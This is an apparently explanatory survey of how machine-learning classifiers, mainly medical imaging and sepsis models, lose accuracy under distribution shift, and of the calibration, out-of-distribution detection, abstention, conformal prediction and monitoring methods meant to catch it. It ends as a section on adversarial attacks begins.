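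Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the ImageNet drop to how the team had matched new images to old ones. The team matched them using a measure of how readily people accept an image's label, and noise in that measure biased the match. After correction, about 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, which is still roughly the X-ray company's whole tolerance of 0.03. Photographs of everyday objects are a poor guide to X-rays, but an inspector who collects new images, even from the same hospitals, should expect the collection and labelling alone to change the score.

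The stable ranking turned out to be common. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared accuracy on familiar and on changed data for more than 3,000 models. When they stretched both scales with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, the models lay close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on new data}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on familiar data}) + b.$$

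The line explained 99.6% of the variance on the rebuilt ImageNet and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. More training data or longer training moved a model along the line but not off it. If this always held, a hospital could choose between two classifiers by comparing their ordinary test scores. It still wouldn't know how much accuracy either would lose, because $a$ and $b$ differ from shift to shift and someone has to measure them on new data.

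One of the exceptions was Camelyon17, a collection of breast-cancer tissue images from five hospitals. Models with about 95% accuracy at the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from 50% to 95% at a new one. Random guessing would score 50%, so some of these models did no better than chance at the new hospital.

In some cases, models that are more accurate on data like their training data are less accurate on different data. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, retrained the last layer of ten networks many times on the Camelyon17 images, partly with a method that pushes each copy to rely on different features. Beyond a certain point, accuracy on images from a new hospital fell as accuracy on images from the training hospitals rose. They found the same pattern in four of five other datasets, and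 argue that earlier researchers missed it because they compared models that were too alike. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to produce this pattern.

The most relevant result for the X-ray company comes from *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to separate normal images from images with any finding, then tested them on a fifth collection. Over all 71,433 test images, models with higher accuracy on familiar data also did better on the new data, with a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used a computer to search for a large subset on which the opposite held, and found one of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, with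 a correlation of −0.60.

A search like this is bound to find something, so the subset could be an artefact. To check, the team measured the correlation on models that were not used in the search. Random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the hardest images had almost none. Models that improved overall also did worse on two recognisable medical groups, patients with pleural conditions (diseases of the membrane around the lungs) and patients with an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the region around the heart). A company could therefore release a version 2.2 that scores better overall in every hospital but does worse on those patients.

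### Benchmarks of real shifts

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is the most widely used collection of realistic shifts. Specialists in each field helped choose its ten tasks. Six of the tasks give an idea of how much accuracy is lost under ordinary training.

| Task | What changes | Measure | Familiar data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue images | New hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
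| Detect toxic online comments | Worst-served demographic group instead of the average | Accuracy | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Classify land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | Accuracy | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Count wheat heads in field photographs | New places and seasons | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Recognise animals in camera-trap photographs | New cameras | Macro F1, which combines missed and false detections | 47.0% | 31.0% |
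| Complete program code | New projects | Accuracy | 75.4% | 67.9% |

These losses are larger than we should expect for a typical product, because Koh and colleagues kept only tasks with a large drop. The 20-point loss in the table therefore can't be assumed for a new product. They also describe real shifts that caused little loss, such as a change of location in a driving data set and a change of users in online reviews.

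They also explain why a gap is hard to measure fairly. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder for any model to count. If a model trained in Europe does badly in North America, the model may be fragile, or the American fields may just be difficult. To find out which, the team trained a second model on a mixture that included American images and tested it on the American fields. It reached 63.3%, against 49.6% for the European model, so most of the difficulty came from the shift. In the X-ray case, suppose sensitivity falls to 0.88 at a new hospital, so that more patients miss treatment. If a model trained on images from that hospital reaches 0.94, the company can close most of the gap by retraining. If it reaches only 0.89, the patients there are harder to diagnose and retraining would help little.

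*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) scores how much each patient at a new hospital differs from those in the model's development data, and reports errors separately for similar and dissimilar patients. Errors rose with dissimilarity at every hospital in the test. A model with a poor overall result might therefore be unsuitable for one kind of patient and fine for the rest, which a hospital could act on.

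Gardner and colleagues built 15 tasks from data in tables, the kind lenders mostly use, and tested 19 methods on them. A strong standard model lost between 1.25 points of accuracy, when predicting income in a new region, and 34.49 points, when predicting whether pupils at a new school would answer the next question correctly. They too left out tasks without a measurable gap. A credit model for home-equity loans lost 22.58 points on borrowers whose external risk ratings differed from those in its training data, which should concern any lender that wants to use an old model for a new group of customers.

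Gardner and colleagues also found that the size of the accuracy loss was correlated with the change in $P(Y)$, at about 0.7, but had no clear relation to their measures of covariate or concept shift. If that holds elsewhere, a lender could use the difference in default rates between its old and new customers as an early warning. However, a correlation across 15 tasks doesn't prove that label shift caused the losses.

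### Pneumonia and sepsis in unfamiliar hospitals

Accuracy can also appear to drop because the starting score was inflated. The pooled pneumonia model of Zech and colleagues had an AUC of 0.931 across its two training sites combined and 0.815 in Indiana. But it reached only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so it ranked patients in Indiana at least as well as it ranked patients within either training site. The 0.931 was inflated because the model used a patient's hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia, which doesn't help a doctor who works at only one site.

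The loss is clearer in their single-site models. The model trained at Mount Sinai fell from 0.802 to 0.717 when tested at the NIH, and the model trained at the NIH fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Neither lost a statistically detectable amount in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the pooled model's 95% interval there runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Some of the loss may also come from differences in what each site counted as pneumonia, since curators read the Indiana reports by hand while a different language program processed the reports at each of the other two sites.

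In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. An external test published by Wong and colleagues in 2021 found an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33%, and 12% of alarms correct, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across several such tests. One suspected cause is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well without giving them new information.

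Epic replaced the model in 2022 with a version that each hospital system can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. It was clearly better than the old model, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same visits. More than 100 organisations were still using the old model in August 2025.

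The model nevertheless performed rather differently at the four health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alarm threshold at a score of 14 out of 100, and Emory at 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold. The share of alarms that were correct ranged from 13% to 26%, and differences in how common sepsis was don't explain the order. Michigan had more than twice MetroHealth's rate of sepsis, yet 13% of its alarms were correct, compared with 20% at MetroHealth.

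Length of stay is a likely explanation. The software computes a new score every 15 minutes, and each score is another chance for a false alarm. The median patient received 93 scores in Michigan, 83 in Oregon, 16 at Emory and 11 at MetroHealth, and specificity rose in the same order, from 0.83 to 0.88, 0.94 and 0.96. Four sites are too few to establish a cause, but if length of stay is the cause, testing the model one score at a time would not have revealed the problem.

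The alarm could also create a feedback loop by affecting which patients count as sepsis cases. The study counted a patient as a case only after a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alarm may prompt a doctor to order them. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed near their historical level after the alarm's launch, which suggests that any such effect was small.

### Do newer medical models lose less?

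Much of this evidence is old by the standards of the field. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can be adapted to particular tasks. These models seem to do better overall, but they still reflect features specific to the hospitals that supplied their training data.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten foundation models for tissue images. Laboratories stain tissue in slightly different ways, and all ten models represented those differences strongly. It was easier to predict the hospital from a model's internal representation than to predict the type of cancer. When a classifier built on these models got a cancer type wrong, it was typically because the image resembled images of another cancer from the same hospital.

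*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) found that only one of ten models represented biology more strongly than the hospital, and only barely. A later comparison of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues gave robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877, where 1 is full robustness. Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). Correcting both the stain colours and the internal representations didn't remove the drop in accuracy between hospitals.

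In radiology, *nnFoundation* (2026) reports how well models outline structures in three-dimensional scans, using the Dice score, which is 1 when the outline matches the reference exactly. Across seven pairs of familiar and new data, a pretrained network fell from 0.849 to 0.749, and the same network without pretraining fell from 0.824 to 0.704. Pretraining raised both scores but reduced the loss only from 0.12 to 0.10. For models that read health records, *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes substantial losses between institutions as routine. Using a recent foundation model therefore seems a weak reason for a provider to skip tests at new hospitals.

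### Why equal test scores can hide different models

Training a model means searching for parameters with a low average error on the training data. A modern network has so many parameters that very different settings reach nearly the same error, and small random choices, such as the starting values, decide which setting training produces. The training data and the test score therefore don't determine how the model will treat unfamiliar inputs, a problem that Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named underspecification.

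Shortcut learning makes differences between real and training data dangerous. Say the company trains version 2.1 twice and gets two models that nobody could tell apart on its own test data, both with a sensitivity of 0.95. One model relies on clouded lung tissue. The other relies partly on the look of images from portable machines, because staff often use those machines for patients too ill to leave their beds. This is quite possible because Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell from a portable X-ray which department it came from. In a hospital that uses portable machines for everybody, the second model would flag many healthy patients.

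Koh and colleagues saw something similar when they repeated their ordinary training on the tissue images. Accuracy at the new hospital averaged 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs. One run's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the next run's, even when the training procedure is identical. An assessor should treat a shift test as evidence about only the trained version tested, and ask for a new test whenever the company retrains, even if the ordinary score hasn't changed.

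Teney and colleagues describe a worse case, which they call misspecification, where the shortcut improves accuracy on familiar data. The model with the best test score therefore uses the shortcut, and a company that always ships its top-scoring model will reliably pick one that does worse on unfamiliar data.

### What reduces the loss

The most dependable remedy is to train the system on data from the places where it will be used. In the WILDS tests, adding data from the new setting raised accuracy in classifying land use from 32.3% to 48.6% in the worst region. But someone has to collect and label those data before the system can be useful there.

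The pooled pneumonia model shows that variety alone isn't enough. When Zech and colleagues selected patients so that both training sites had the same pneumonia rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as on familiar data. The company should therefore collect data from many hospitals and check that neither the hospital, the machine nor the ward predicts the diagnosis. Randomly altering the training images also helps somewhat. Miller and colleagues found that strong alterations to the tissue images narrowed the spread of results at the new hospital but didn't eliminate it.

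Large-scale pretraining has had mixed results. It improved results on the scans in *nnFoundation*. In the camera-trap task, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, but for the satellite images both followed the same line. For the tissue images, pretraining on ordinary photographs didn't make results at the new hospital any more predictable.

Reweighting gives some training cases more influence than others, so that the data resemble the new setting. It is sound when only the prevalence has changed and the new prevalence is known. In that case, a simpler correction is to adjust the model's output. If a score means a 50% chance of pneumonia where 10% of patients have it, the same score means about a 15.5% chance where 2% do. The adjustment gives the hospital accurate probabilities, but the model separates sick from healthy patients no better than before.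 Results are poor without knowledge of the new setting. In TableShift, the methods meant for label shift (a change in prevalence) often lowered accuracy on both familiar and new data.

Worst-group training replaces the average error with the error of the group that fares worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}(\theta)\mid \text{group } g\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. On the toxic-comment task, the method raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 56.0% to 70.0%, still far below the average of 92.2%. On the other nine WILDS tasks, it did slightly or clearly worse than ordinary training. This makes sense because the method can protect only groups that are in the training data, and in many of those tasks the test data came from a new hospital, camera or laboratory that was not.

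Researchers have also developed many methods for settings absent from the training data, mostly by penalising features that behave differently across training sites. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared several of them on DomainBed, a benchmark of seven data sets, and tuned every method with the same care. Ordinary training matched or beat them all. The paper also argues that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose the final model without using data from the new setting. Results on WILDS and TableShift broadly agree with the finding about ordinary training. In TableShift, the specialised methods did narrow the gap between accuracy on familiar and new data, but they did so by lowering accuracy on familiar data, which is not a useful improvement.

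Critics have replied that DomainBed measured the wrong thing. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that popular benchmarks contain few shifts that make a shortcut harmful, so avoiding shortcuts doesn't improve a method's score. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) objects to starting every model from supervised pretraining (on labelled images) and recommends testing on several new settings at once. Teney and colleagues add that the common practice of choosing the final model by its accuracy on data like the training data discards the models that would have done best in other settings.

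These objections are good and weaken the conclusion that special methods are useless, but they don't provide a reliable method. In intensive care, the best way to adapt a sepsis model depends on the hospital that receives it, according to a summary in *DISCERN* (2026). If a provider says it trained its classifier with a robust method, the assessor still has to ask how that version performed in a new hospital.

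### Results an assessor can use

The best evidence is a test in several hospitals that supplied no training data, with the alarm threshold fixed in advance. The spread between the four sepsis sites shows that one new hospital is too few. The report should list each hospital's prevalence, number of sick patients and share of correct alarms separately. The number of sick patients matters because a test with 39 cases, as at Zech and colleagues' Indiana site, is too small to confirm a tolerance of 0.03. If the company adjusts the model for each buyer, the test should include that adjustment.

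Results by subgroup come next, since a model can do well on average but badly for one group. If the company needs about 200 pneumonia X-rays for each of five machines, and wants separate figures for men and women, it needs 2,000 pneumonia X-rays. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, it must collect about 40,000 X-rays in total. The company can't test every combination, so it should name the groups that matter medically before it sees any results. Salaudeen and colleagues' search could then help it look for groups that nobody thought of.

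Testing on later data is often cheaper, because the hospital already has the data. The company trains on X-rays up to a certain date and tests on those from later years. WILDS did this with satellite images, training on those from 2002 to 2013 and testing on those from 2016 to 2018. Such a test can show the effects of new machines and recording habits, but not those of the product's own launch, so somebody has to repeat it once hospitals are using the product.

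Synthetic corruptions, such as added noise, blur or artificial fog, are weaker evidence. Engineers find them useful because they are easy to produce and isolate a single cause. But Koh and colleagues cite work in which models that withstood corrupted images still failed on images from another source, and one method that helped on standard photographs consistently made performance worse on satellite images. Even one corruption is not a reliable substitute for another. In Miller and colleagues' tests, accuracy under artificial fog correlated almost perfectly with ordinary accuracy, while accuracy under random noise did not. Adding noise is the right test of the X-ray company's claim about noise "up to a stated level". It is little help in predicting accuracy on the five new makes of machine, because a real machine can change contrast, resolution and sharpness at once, and the hospital that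 owns it also has different patients.

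## Can a deployed system detect that its results are no longer reliable?

A deployed system can only partly detect that its results are no longer reliable. For example, software that reads medical images can detect that a new hospital's images differ from its training data, and it can pass doubtful cases to a person. But it can't determine from the images alone how many of its answers are wrong, because that also depends on which patients are sick. Calibration, detection of unfamiliar inputs, abstention and conformal prediction deal with single cases, while monitoring looks for trends across many. All of these methods rely on assumptions that a distribution shift can break.

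### Calibration

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer. The classifier is calibrated if confidence matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are correct. To measure this, researchers sort $N$ answers into bins $B_s$ by confidence and average the gaps, which gives the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_s) - \text{confidence}(B_s)\big|.$$

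Suppose the X-ray classifier gives 500 answers with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 90% are correct, and another 500 with an average confidence of 0.70, of which 70% are correct. Its calibration error is 0.025. But a model with a low calibration error isn't necessarily useful. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a program that gives every patient a 10% chance of having it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a doctor distinguish the patients who have it from those who don't.

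Engineers usually correct a network's miscalibrated confidence with temperature scaling, which divides its raw scores by a number $T$ before converting them to probabilities. A $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it, without changing the answers. Because engineers choose $T$ using familiar validation data, the corrected confidence may still be unreliable on unfamiliar data.

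Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how closely networks' confidence matched their accuracy on ImageNet photographs with 80 combinations of distortion type and strength. In the worst quarter of these tests, the calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) was at least 0.164 for a plain network, 0.129 after temperature scaling, and 0.053 for an ensemble that averaged ten separately trained networks. Calibration got worse for every method as the distortion increased.

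Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three recent image models, unlike older ones, were underconfident on familiar data. Distortion raises confidence relative to accuracy, so it partly cancelled the underconfidence and the models became better calibrated. Temperature scaling removed the underconfidence that had offset the effect of distortion. For one of the models, EVA, it increased the calibration error by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest levels of distortion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that temperature scaling made almost no difference on satellite images under heavy cloud, with an error of 0.400 before and 0.403 after.

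Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, including chest X-rays from a different source. Ensembles of models adapted from foundation models had the best calibration. For single models, adding some irrelevant photographs of textures to the calibration data improved calibration under shift but often worsened it on familiar images. The X-ray company could reasonably use an ensemble, but it should still measure calibration at new hospitals, since a change in prevalence alone can make the probabilities wrong.

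### Unfamiliar inputs

A second technique is meant to detect inputs that don't come from the training distribution. The software scores how unusual each input is and flags those that score above a threshold. The score may be based on how low the network's confidence is, or on the distance between the network's internal representation of the input and those of the training data. Researchers often report results at the threshold that lets 95% of familiar inputs pass.

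How well a system can detect unfamiliar input depends largely on how much the input differs from the training data. For the X-ray classifier, a knee X-ray is a far case, while a chest X-ray of an adult with a lung disease absent from the training data is a near case. Near cases are harder to detect and more likely to reach the product.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 40 methods for detecting inputs unlike the training data and found that none was consistently best. One of the best on ImageNet had an AUC of 0.957 for "far" inputs, which differ clearly from the training data, and 0.782 for "near" inputs, which resemble it more closely. The gap remained in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), where a detector built on CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, missed 18% of a far set and 61% of a near set.

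Suppose 10 of every 1,000 X-rays at a hospital are near cases. A detector with the same rates would flag about 4 of them, along with about 50 ordinary images, so only about 4 in 54 alarms would be correct.

Detection can be even harder on medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans. Plain confidence had an average AUC of 0.53 on near cases, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. When a classifier of surgical instruments labelled something a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar images but 94% on images from robotic operations on pigs, which used different instruments.

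The best detector in that comparison had an average AUC of 0.96, largely because it picked up differences in equipment and staining. It did much worse when the scanner and laboratory stayed the same and only the type of cell was new. The same method was no better than chance on near cases in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet tests. A detector's published score is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work in a different product.

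Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem is inherent, because a network that learns to tell cats from dogs has no reason to learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane. It may therefore confidently call an aeroplane a cat. In one of their tests, a distance-based detector had to spot dogs using a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its AUC was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Larger models and more data improved detection, but slowly.

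An input can also be unfamiliar without the classifier getting it wrong. A detector might flag every image from a new make of X-ray machine even though the classifier labels them correctly, or pass a familiar-looking image that the classifier mislabels.

### Abstention

A system that abstains gives no answer on doubtful cases and hands them to a person. Let $r(x)$ be a risk score, for instance one minus the confidence, and let the system answer only when $r(x) \le \tau$. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) defines the two quantities that matter:

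$$\text{coverage} = P\big(r(X) \le \tau\big), \qquad \text{selective risk} = P\big(\hat{y}(X) \ne Y \mid r(X) \le \tau\big).$$

Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and usually the error rate.

Breast screening shows the trade-off between reducing radiologists' workload and leaving exams with cancer unread. In a 2019 feasibility study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, software scored each exam from 1 to 10, and radiologists would read only those above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 5, they would read 47% fewer exams, but 7% of the exams with cancer would go unread. With a cut-off of 2, they would read 17% fewer, and 1% of the exams with cancer would go unread.

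*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, a Norwegian analysis of 122,969 screening exams, estimates how many cancers would be missed if software dismissed some of the exams. Two radiologists reading every exam found cancer in 0.61% of them. If the software dismissed exams with scores in the lower half of its scale, radiologists would have half as much to read and would find cancer in 0.60% of all exams. If they read only the exams with the top score, they would find cancer in 0.53%, or about 80 fewer cancers per 100,000 exams.

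Those rules used only the suspicion score. Verboom and colleagues added a separate measure of uncertainty, according to The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading*. The software decided alone when it was certain, and two radiologists read the rest. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that radiologists still had to read 61.9% of the 41,469 Dutch exams, and that cancer detection stayed comparable to ordinary double reading. But the exams dated from 2003 to 2018, and Verboom said in RSNA's *AI Improves Mammogram Interpretation* that the next step should ideally be a prospective trial.

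These figures may not hold at a new hospital. Abstention works only if the risk score rises when the model errs, and the "grasper" classifier would have kept exactly the cases it should have handed over. A model can also hand over too many cases. If a threshold that sent 20% of X-rays to radiologists in the company's tests sends 60% in a new hospital, the department may not have the staff to read them carefully. An abstention claim should therefore include both the error rate and the share of cases handed over for each test hospital.

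### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces any model's single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose the company has 999 X-rays with known diagnoses that it didn't use in training, and accepts an error rate of $\alpha = 0.1$.

1. For each of the 999, it computes a score: one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. High scores mean bad predictions.
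2. It sorts the scores and takes the one with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 1000 \times 0.9 \rceil = 900$. This 900th smallest score is the threshold.
3. For a new patient $X$, the set $C(X)$ contains every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.62, a diagnosis enters the set when the model gives it a probability of at least 0.38. When the model gives a patient an 80% chance of pneumonia, the set contains only pneumonia. At 55%, it contains both diagnoses, and the hospital can treat that as an abstention.

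The guarantee is

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

If the new patient is just like the 999, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of falling in the first 900. Ties can only raise that chance. The guarantee holds even with a bad model, but the sets are larger and less useful.

The guarantee holds on average over all patients. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, a system that gave the set "no pneumonia" for everyone would be right 95% of the time and miss every sick patient. Using separate thresholds for sick and healthy patients solves this, provided the company has enough confirmed cases of each.

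"Just like the 999" means that the old and new cases are exchangeable, so shuffling them wouldn't change their joint probability. Randomly splitting one data set ensures this, but it isn't guaranteed for patients at a new hospital. If noisier images there push the scores up so that only 780 of 1,000 patients have scores below 0.62, the prediction sets contain the correct answer 78% of the time, and the software's output doesn't show this.

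*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested methods on seven engineering data sets. Each method had to give a range that contains the true value 95% of the time. On familiar data, the conformal methods' ranges contained it at least 94.6% of the time on every data set. Under severe shifts, such as concrete older than any tested sample or an engine fault absent from the training data, the average for the 11 methods that always gave a range fell to between 40% and 75%.

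Weighted conformal prediction corrects for one kind of shift. If patients over 80 make up 10% of the 999 cases but 40% of the new hospital's patients, each older case gets a weight of 4 and each younger one a weight of two thirds. The threshold is roughly the score at which the running total of the weights reaches 90% of their sum. This restores the guarantee if the weights are correct and the chance of disease for a given image hasn't changed.

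The weighted method can't create information about patients missing from the calibration data. In the severe shifts that Lawal and colleagues tested, it returned an unlimited range, which amounts to abstaining, on 85% of cases on average. When it predicted concrete strength, the few limited ranges it gave contained the true value only 67% of the time. Exact weights led to just as much abstention, so better weight estimates wouldn't have reduced it.

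### Monitoring when outcomes arrive late

All four techniques judge one case at a time. A lender or hospital also wants to know whether its cases as a whole have changed. If outcomes arrive quickly, it can track the model's error rate. A lender that counts a default as a missed payment within the first year has to wait a year for complete results, and by then it will have used the same model to issue another year of loans.

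In the meantime it can compare inputs. One common measure is the population stability index. With $p_i$ as the share of past applicants in group $i$ and $q_i$ as the share now,

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Suppose applicants with low, middle and high incomes made up 30%, 40% and 30% of a lender's training data and now make up 15%, 30% and 55% of its applicants. The population stability index, which measures this shift, is about 0.28. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives 0.25 as an example of an alarm threshold, so the lender would get an alarm, although richer applicants may well be safer. In a recession, applicants might have the same income mix as in the training data but default twice as often, and the index would be zero. Input monitoring can therefore raise alarms about harmless changes and miss harmful ones, so the lender should also monitor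 early outcomes such as missed first payments.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy on new cases before anyone knows the correct answers. The simplest uses the model's average confidence, so an average of 88% gives an estimate that 88% of answers are correct. This estimate is reliable only while the model stays calibrated. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Guillory and colleagues that estimates based on confidence get worse under natural shifts. Another method reweights old cases with known answers so that they resemble the new ones, and it relies on the same assumptions as weighted conformal prediction.

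A third method uses the share of images flagged to estimate how many alarms are correct. Version 2.1 of the X-ray classifier has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, so if a share $\pi$ of patients has pneumonia, it flags a share $0.95\pi + 0.30(1-\pi)$ of images. If it flags 36.5% of images at a hospital, then $\pi$ is 10% and about 26% of alarms are correct. But this assumes that sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. If 1% of patients have pneumonia and a new machine has lowered the specificity to 0.64, the classifier flags almost the same share of images, but fewer than 3% of its alarms are correct.

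A closer look at the images might separate those two explanations. In general, though, no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled cases without an assumption about the shift. Accuracy on the new data is the average of $P(Y = f(X) \mid X)$ over the new inputs, where $f(X)$ is the model's answer. Unlabelled cases can be used to estimate $P(X)$, but they contain no information about $P(Y \mid X)$. If two hospitals had identical images but opposite diagnoses for every image, a classifier with 90% accuracy in the first would have 10% in the second. Any estimate from the images would be the same for both, so it would be wrong by at least 40 percentage points in one of them. Real changes, such as a new rule for recording pneumonia, are milder, but they can't be detected from the images either.

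The solution is to obtain correct answers for some of the images. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays that software reports as normal without a radiologist. Such an audit takes time. Suppose a hospital takes 200 X-rays a day, 5% of patients have pneumonia, and radiologists re-read a tenth of the images that version 2.1 doesn't flag. Collecting 1,000 re-read images takes about 75 days. They should contain about 4 missed cases if the sensitivity is still 0.95, and about 11 if it has fallen to 0.85. An alarm set at 8 or more missed cases would go off about 4% of the time if the sensitivity hadn't fallen, and would fail to go off about 13% of the time if it had. Over those 75 days, the fall would cause about 75 additional missed cases of pneumonia.

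### What monitoring has caught in hospitals

Clinical models have deteriorated after deployment. *From model failure to system harm* describes a model used nationally by the US Veterans Health Administration whose false positives rose over time, so that a smaller share of its alarms were correct. It also cites a long-running study of models for acute kidney injury, in which performance drifted unevenly and updating the models could improve it.

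Many hospitals aren't set up to notice when a system's results are no longer reliable. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* finds that monitoring in radiology often consists of informal user feedback, retrospective audits and incident reports, which may not reveal a problem promptly. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, American and European regulators urge monitoring but don't specify how to detect a decline in performance.

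Hospitals seem to have published very little about how long faults last before anyone notices, or how many monitoring alarms are false. Epic's first sepsis model gives some idea of the delay, since it had been out for three years before an outside test found that it performed poorly. False alarms would probably be common, because a hospital that tracks 20 measures every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect one a month. Staff may then stop responding to alarms, as clinicians do with repeated alerts from the models themselves.

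### Monitoring as a substitute for robustness

The case for relying on monitoring is partly sound, because no test before sale can include every future hospital. Some problems, such as feedback loops, also begin only when people use the product, so monitoring is the only way to find them.

But monitoring only limits how long harm lasts, not how much occurs each day. In the audit example, the fall in sensitivity from 0.95 to 0.85 means one additional missed case a day. If the hospital needs 75 days to detect the fall and 30 more to act, it misses 105 additional cases. A more robust classifier that lost only 0.03 would miss about 32 more in the same period, although so small a fall would also take longer to detect. For decisions whose outcomes take a long time to appear, such as loans, detection is so slow that robustness before launch matters more. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the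 EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists drift detection, calibration and human fallback alongside stress tests and simulated attacks as ways to check compliance with Article 15.

The 30 days also depend on someone being required to act. Many organisations still used the old sepsis model four years after that test, which suggests that knowing about a fault isn't enough. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but a hospital also needs its own rule. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends a named owner for monitoring and "stop rules". *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists the possible responses as review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal, depending on the risk. For the X-ray classifier, the contract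 could require the head of radiology to have every image read again from the next day if an audit of 1,000 unflagged images finds 8 missed cases. It could also require the company to explain the result within a fixed time.

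## Which attacks on machine learning matter for deployed systems?

An attack matters for a deployed system if somebody would gain from it, has the access it requires, and has no easier way to get the same result. Much of the research concerns attacks that don't meet these conditions, because the attacker needs a copy of the model and complete control over the pixels. Assessors still need that research because it explains why tiny changes to an input can make an accurate model fail, and it documents many defences that looked strong until someone attacked them properly.

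### How a tiny change moves a score

The simplest image classifier multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and reports pneumonia if the total is above zero:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b.$$

Suppose an attacker may change every value by at most $\varepsilon$. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative. The score then rises by

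$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

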